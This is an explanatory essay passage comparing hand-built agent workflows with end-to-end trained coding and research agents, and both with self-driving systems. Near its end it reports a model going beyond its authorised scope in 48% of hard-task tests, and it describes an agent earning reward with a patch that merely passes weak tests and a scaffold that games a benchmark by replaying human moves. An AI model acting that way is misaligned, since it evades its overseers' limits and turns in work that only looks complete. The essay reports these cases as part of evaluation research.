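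6. The workflow keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then those that pass the new test, and submits the most common one.

In Agentless, the model never chooses what to do next. *PatchPilot* (2025) calls this human-based planning, as opposed to agent-based planning, in which the model directs the process. In 2024 Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, at an average cost of $0.70, the best result of any open-source system at the time. Xia and colleagues argued that an agent choosing its own actions could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, making it extremely hard to find the turn where it went wrong.

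In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained a model to choose its own steps. The model receives the bug report and tools for running commands, searching, editing and submitting. For the date bug, it might search for "February", run the date function with a leap year, edit a line and run the tests. If the tests fail, it might go back to searching.

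The team started with an open model, Qwen2.5-72B. They ran it ten times on each training problem and trained it on the attempts that passed the tests. Reinforcement learning came next. The model again made ten attempts at each problem, and an attempt earned 1 if its final patch passed the tests and 0 if it didn't, with a deduction for taking too many steps. The training software then compared each attempt with the other nine:

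advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If three of the ten attempts pass and none is too long, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.5 and each failure about −0.65. Training makes everything the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely and everything it wrote in a failed one less likely. It therefore reinforces a pointless search in a successful attempt as much as the edit that fixed the bug, and separating the two takes many more attempts.

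On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, the model's success rate rose from 11.4% to 20.5% after the first stage and to 39.0% after reinforcement learning. The tools stayed the same, so the gain came from training. The final rate can't be compared with Agentless's 32%, because the models and problems were different.

Training a language-model agent with reinforcement learning is end-to-end in a looser sense than training a car's driving system. Backpropagation can't carry an error back through a shell command, so training uses a reward to adjust one model that makes all the decisions. Developers can also train a single stage of a fixed workflow. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) keeps stages like those of Agentless and uses reinforcement learning to improve only how the model writes patches.

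### OpenAI's research agent

OpenAI's Deep Research, launched in early 2025, searches the web for five to thirty minutes and writes a report. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Josh Tobin, who helped lead the product, recalled building agents at a startup as a graph of operations. Language models made decisions at some points in the graph, but people set the overall sequence in advance. This approach produced prototypes quickly but failed in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models also often made poor decisions because their training had covered only similar tasks.

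OpenAI instead took its o3 reasoning model, gave it a browser and a programming tool, and trained it end to end on difficult research tasks. Tobin's colleague Isa Fulford said no hand-written program could be as flexible, because the agent has to change its strategy when it finds something unexpected. Tobin's general advice, which was close to the bitter lesson, was that people think they can write something smarter than what the model does, but usually turn out to be wrong as models improve.

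Fulford also thought a fixed, hand-written workflow made sense for a specific, predictable task. Tobin said that a hard rule, such as a ban on touching a certain database, belongs in hand-written code and not in the model.

Their account helps explain why OpenAI changed its approach but is weak evidence of how much the change helped. They gave no comparison with a hand-built graph using the same model, and Fulford credited much of the product's analytical ability to o3 itself.

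### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* by removing one part of a scaffold at a time. One part was a written plan that the model updated as it worked. Another was a set of ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files. Without these tools, the model had only a command line. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that each model solved.

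| Model | Full scaffold | No written plan | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

In the Nemotron family, the smallest model depended heavily on both parts, and the largest did slightly better without them. But Mistral's model, the best of the four with the full scaffold, lost a third of its successes without the ready-made tools, so a strong model can still depend on an interface that suits it.

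Managing the context helped even the largest model when the context window was small. With a 32,000-token window, Nemotron-3 550B solved 6.4% of the problems if the scaffold stopped when the window was full, and 55.6% if it shortened and summarised older material. With 128,000 tokens, the difference was only six percentage points.

Comparisons of complete scaffolds also give mixed results. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and in two elaborate products, Claude Code and OpenCode. On 45 hard problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 with the minimal scaffold, 36 or 37 with Claude Code and 38 with OpenCode. Across all the models, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of these problems, the same share as rerunning an unchanged setup, while changing the model altered the outcome of 26%.

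There were exceptions. On a larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds with one Qwen model, partly, it seems, because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard problems. The choice of scaffold also changed the cost by a factor of three to four for one model.

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested smaller models and found differences of up to 44 points between scaffolds. Agentless, which follows a fixed workflow, solved 39, 23 and 17 of 100 problems with three models, while the best scaffold that let the model choose its steps solved 63, 51 and 54. The gap overstates the weakness of the fixed workflow, because Agentless wrote only one patch per problem and did not use tests to select it. Even so, with Qwen3-Coder-Next, Agentless beat SWE-agent, which also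 let the model choose its steps, by 39 to 22.

Training can also make a model dependent on its scaffold. Devstral-Small, which Mistral developed with the makers of OpenHands, solved 54 problems in OpenHands and only 22 in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han cite another study in which models trained on recordings from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. Hand-written plans and tools tend to matter less as models improve, but a mismatch between model and scaffold can still hurt performance substantially.

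### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. Those are the best results at any reasoning setting, but the gap appears at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
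|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry from one move to the next any notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter differed by also preserving Astra's private reasoning between requests and using compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the effect in July using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so these test conditions differed from those in training. Retaining the reasoning and turning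 on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

Neither setting includes instructions on how to play. The result therefore shows that the software around a model can matter a lot, but it doesn't support dividing a task into hand-written steps. The result is closer to Elluswamy's complaint that a narrow interface loses information.

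Models should be compared using the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

A scaffold can even contain the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, which is one reason ARC Prize keeps tailored scaffolds off its official leaderboard. But software can also produce useful scaffolding. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from revising the scaffold automatically. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move.

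### Where agents resemble driving systems

Mobileye made part of this comparison itself when it likened its compound system to ChatGPT. Fulford, Tobin and the researchers who tested coding agents don't discuss cars in the work cited here, so the more detailed parallels are inferences from the separate evidence on cars and agents.

Hand-set interfaces lose information in both fields. If Agentless leaves the date-handling file off its list, the later steps never receive the code that needs fixing, just as a planner cannot react to an object that perception has no label for. When Agentless chose files by name alone, its list included the right ones in about 79% of problems. *PatchPilot* adds that Agentless cannot reconsider where the bug is if all its patches fail. Puzzle games also require a choice of interface. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a scaffold can present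 them as images, grids of symbols or summaries of objects.

Driving systems and language-model agents can both learn steps that nobody wrote down when they are trained on the final outcome, but what they learn depends on how people score success. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the coding agent DeepSWE learned from verified task completion alone. With that kind of reward, a patch that accepts 29 February in every year could earn full reward if no test covers non-leap years. Similarly, a driving reward that omits courtesy does not train a car to let an oncoming driver through.

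Readable intermediate steps help engineers find mistakes, such as whether Agentless excluded the right file in its first step or wrote a bad patch later. A trained agent leaves a log of its commands, which records the actions themselves, unlike the object list that Tesla's network can produce alongside its driving. The reasons for the commands are harder to check. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so Astra's higher score came with less insight into how it played. Waymo also gives up some insight into its system when its components exchange learned vectors.

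Permission checks around an agent resemble the safety envelope around a planner. In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, ordinary code rejects any file path outside the project and classifies each action as "allow", "ask" or "deny", regardless of how the model chose it. If the label is "ask", a person decides, much as a Level 2 car depends on its driver.

Both kinds of system also need new tests after every update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. The test is OpenAI's own, and the announcement doesn't give the number of cases alongside the result. If there were 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of thumb for zero failures. Scaffolds change as well, and popular ones have more than two releases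 a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. They also cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged setup differed by up to six points, so a single run after an update can easily miss a small regression.

### Where the comparison fails

A programmer can undo many of an agent's actions by restoring an earlier version of the code. Agentless can write 40 patches and discard 39. The agent that Golubev and colleagues trained solved 39.0% of problems in one attempt, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded on 58.4% of them. A car beside a double-parked truck, however, gets only one attempt. Some agent actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a database, cannot be undone either, and the case for checking them externally is nearly as strong as in driving.

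Software is also easier to check automatically than driving. A coding agent can train by running an isolated copy of the real program, whereas a driving simulator has to approximate how other people behave. Success with reinforcement learning on code is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work as well on the road. Automatic checks of code can still be wrong. Agentless wrote tests that reproduced the bug in 213 problems, but only 94 of those tests passed when Xia and colleagues applied the correct fix.

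Latency matters much less for most agents than for cars. Deep Research can spend half an hour on a question, while a car has to respond to a child in the road within a fraction of a second. An agent therefore has time to use a large model, check its work and ask the user what they meant. Waymo has to shrink its models to fit in the car, and the car has no time to consult a passenger before braking.

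Agents also handle more varied tasks than cars do. People have used Deep Research to choose restaurants in Japan and to settle a question about an Austrian general. No fixed workflow could cover all such requests, so the argument for letting the model choose its steps is stronger for a general-purpose agent than for a car. Driving involves many unusual situations, but engineers can define lanes, vehicles and traffic lights once and refine those definitions for years.

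Language-model agents have no equivalent of the type approval that RDW gave Tesla's supervised system. A developer can remove a planning step from a coding agent as soon as tests show the model does as well without it. A carmaker that removes a readable stage may also have to replace the part of its safety case that relied on testing it.
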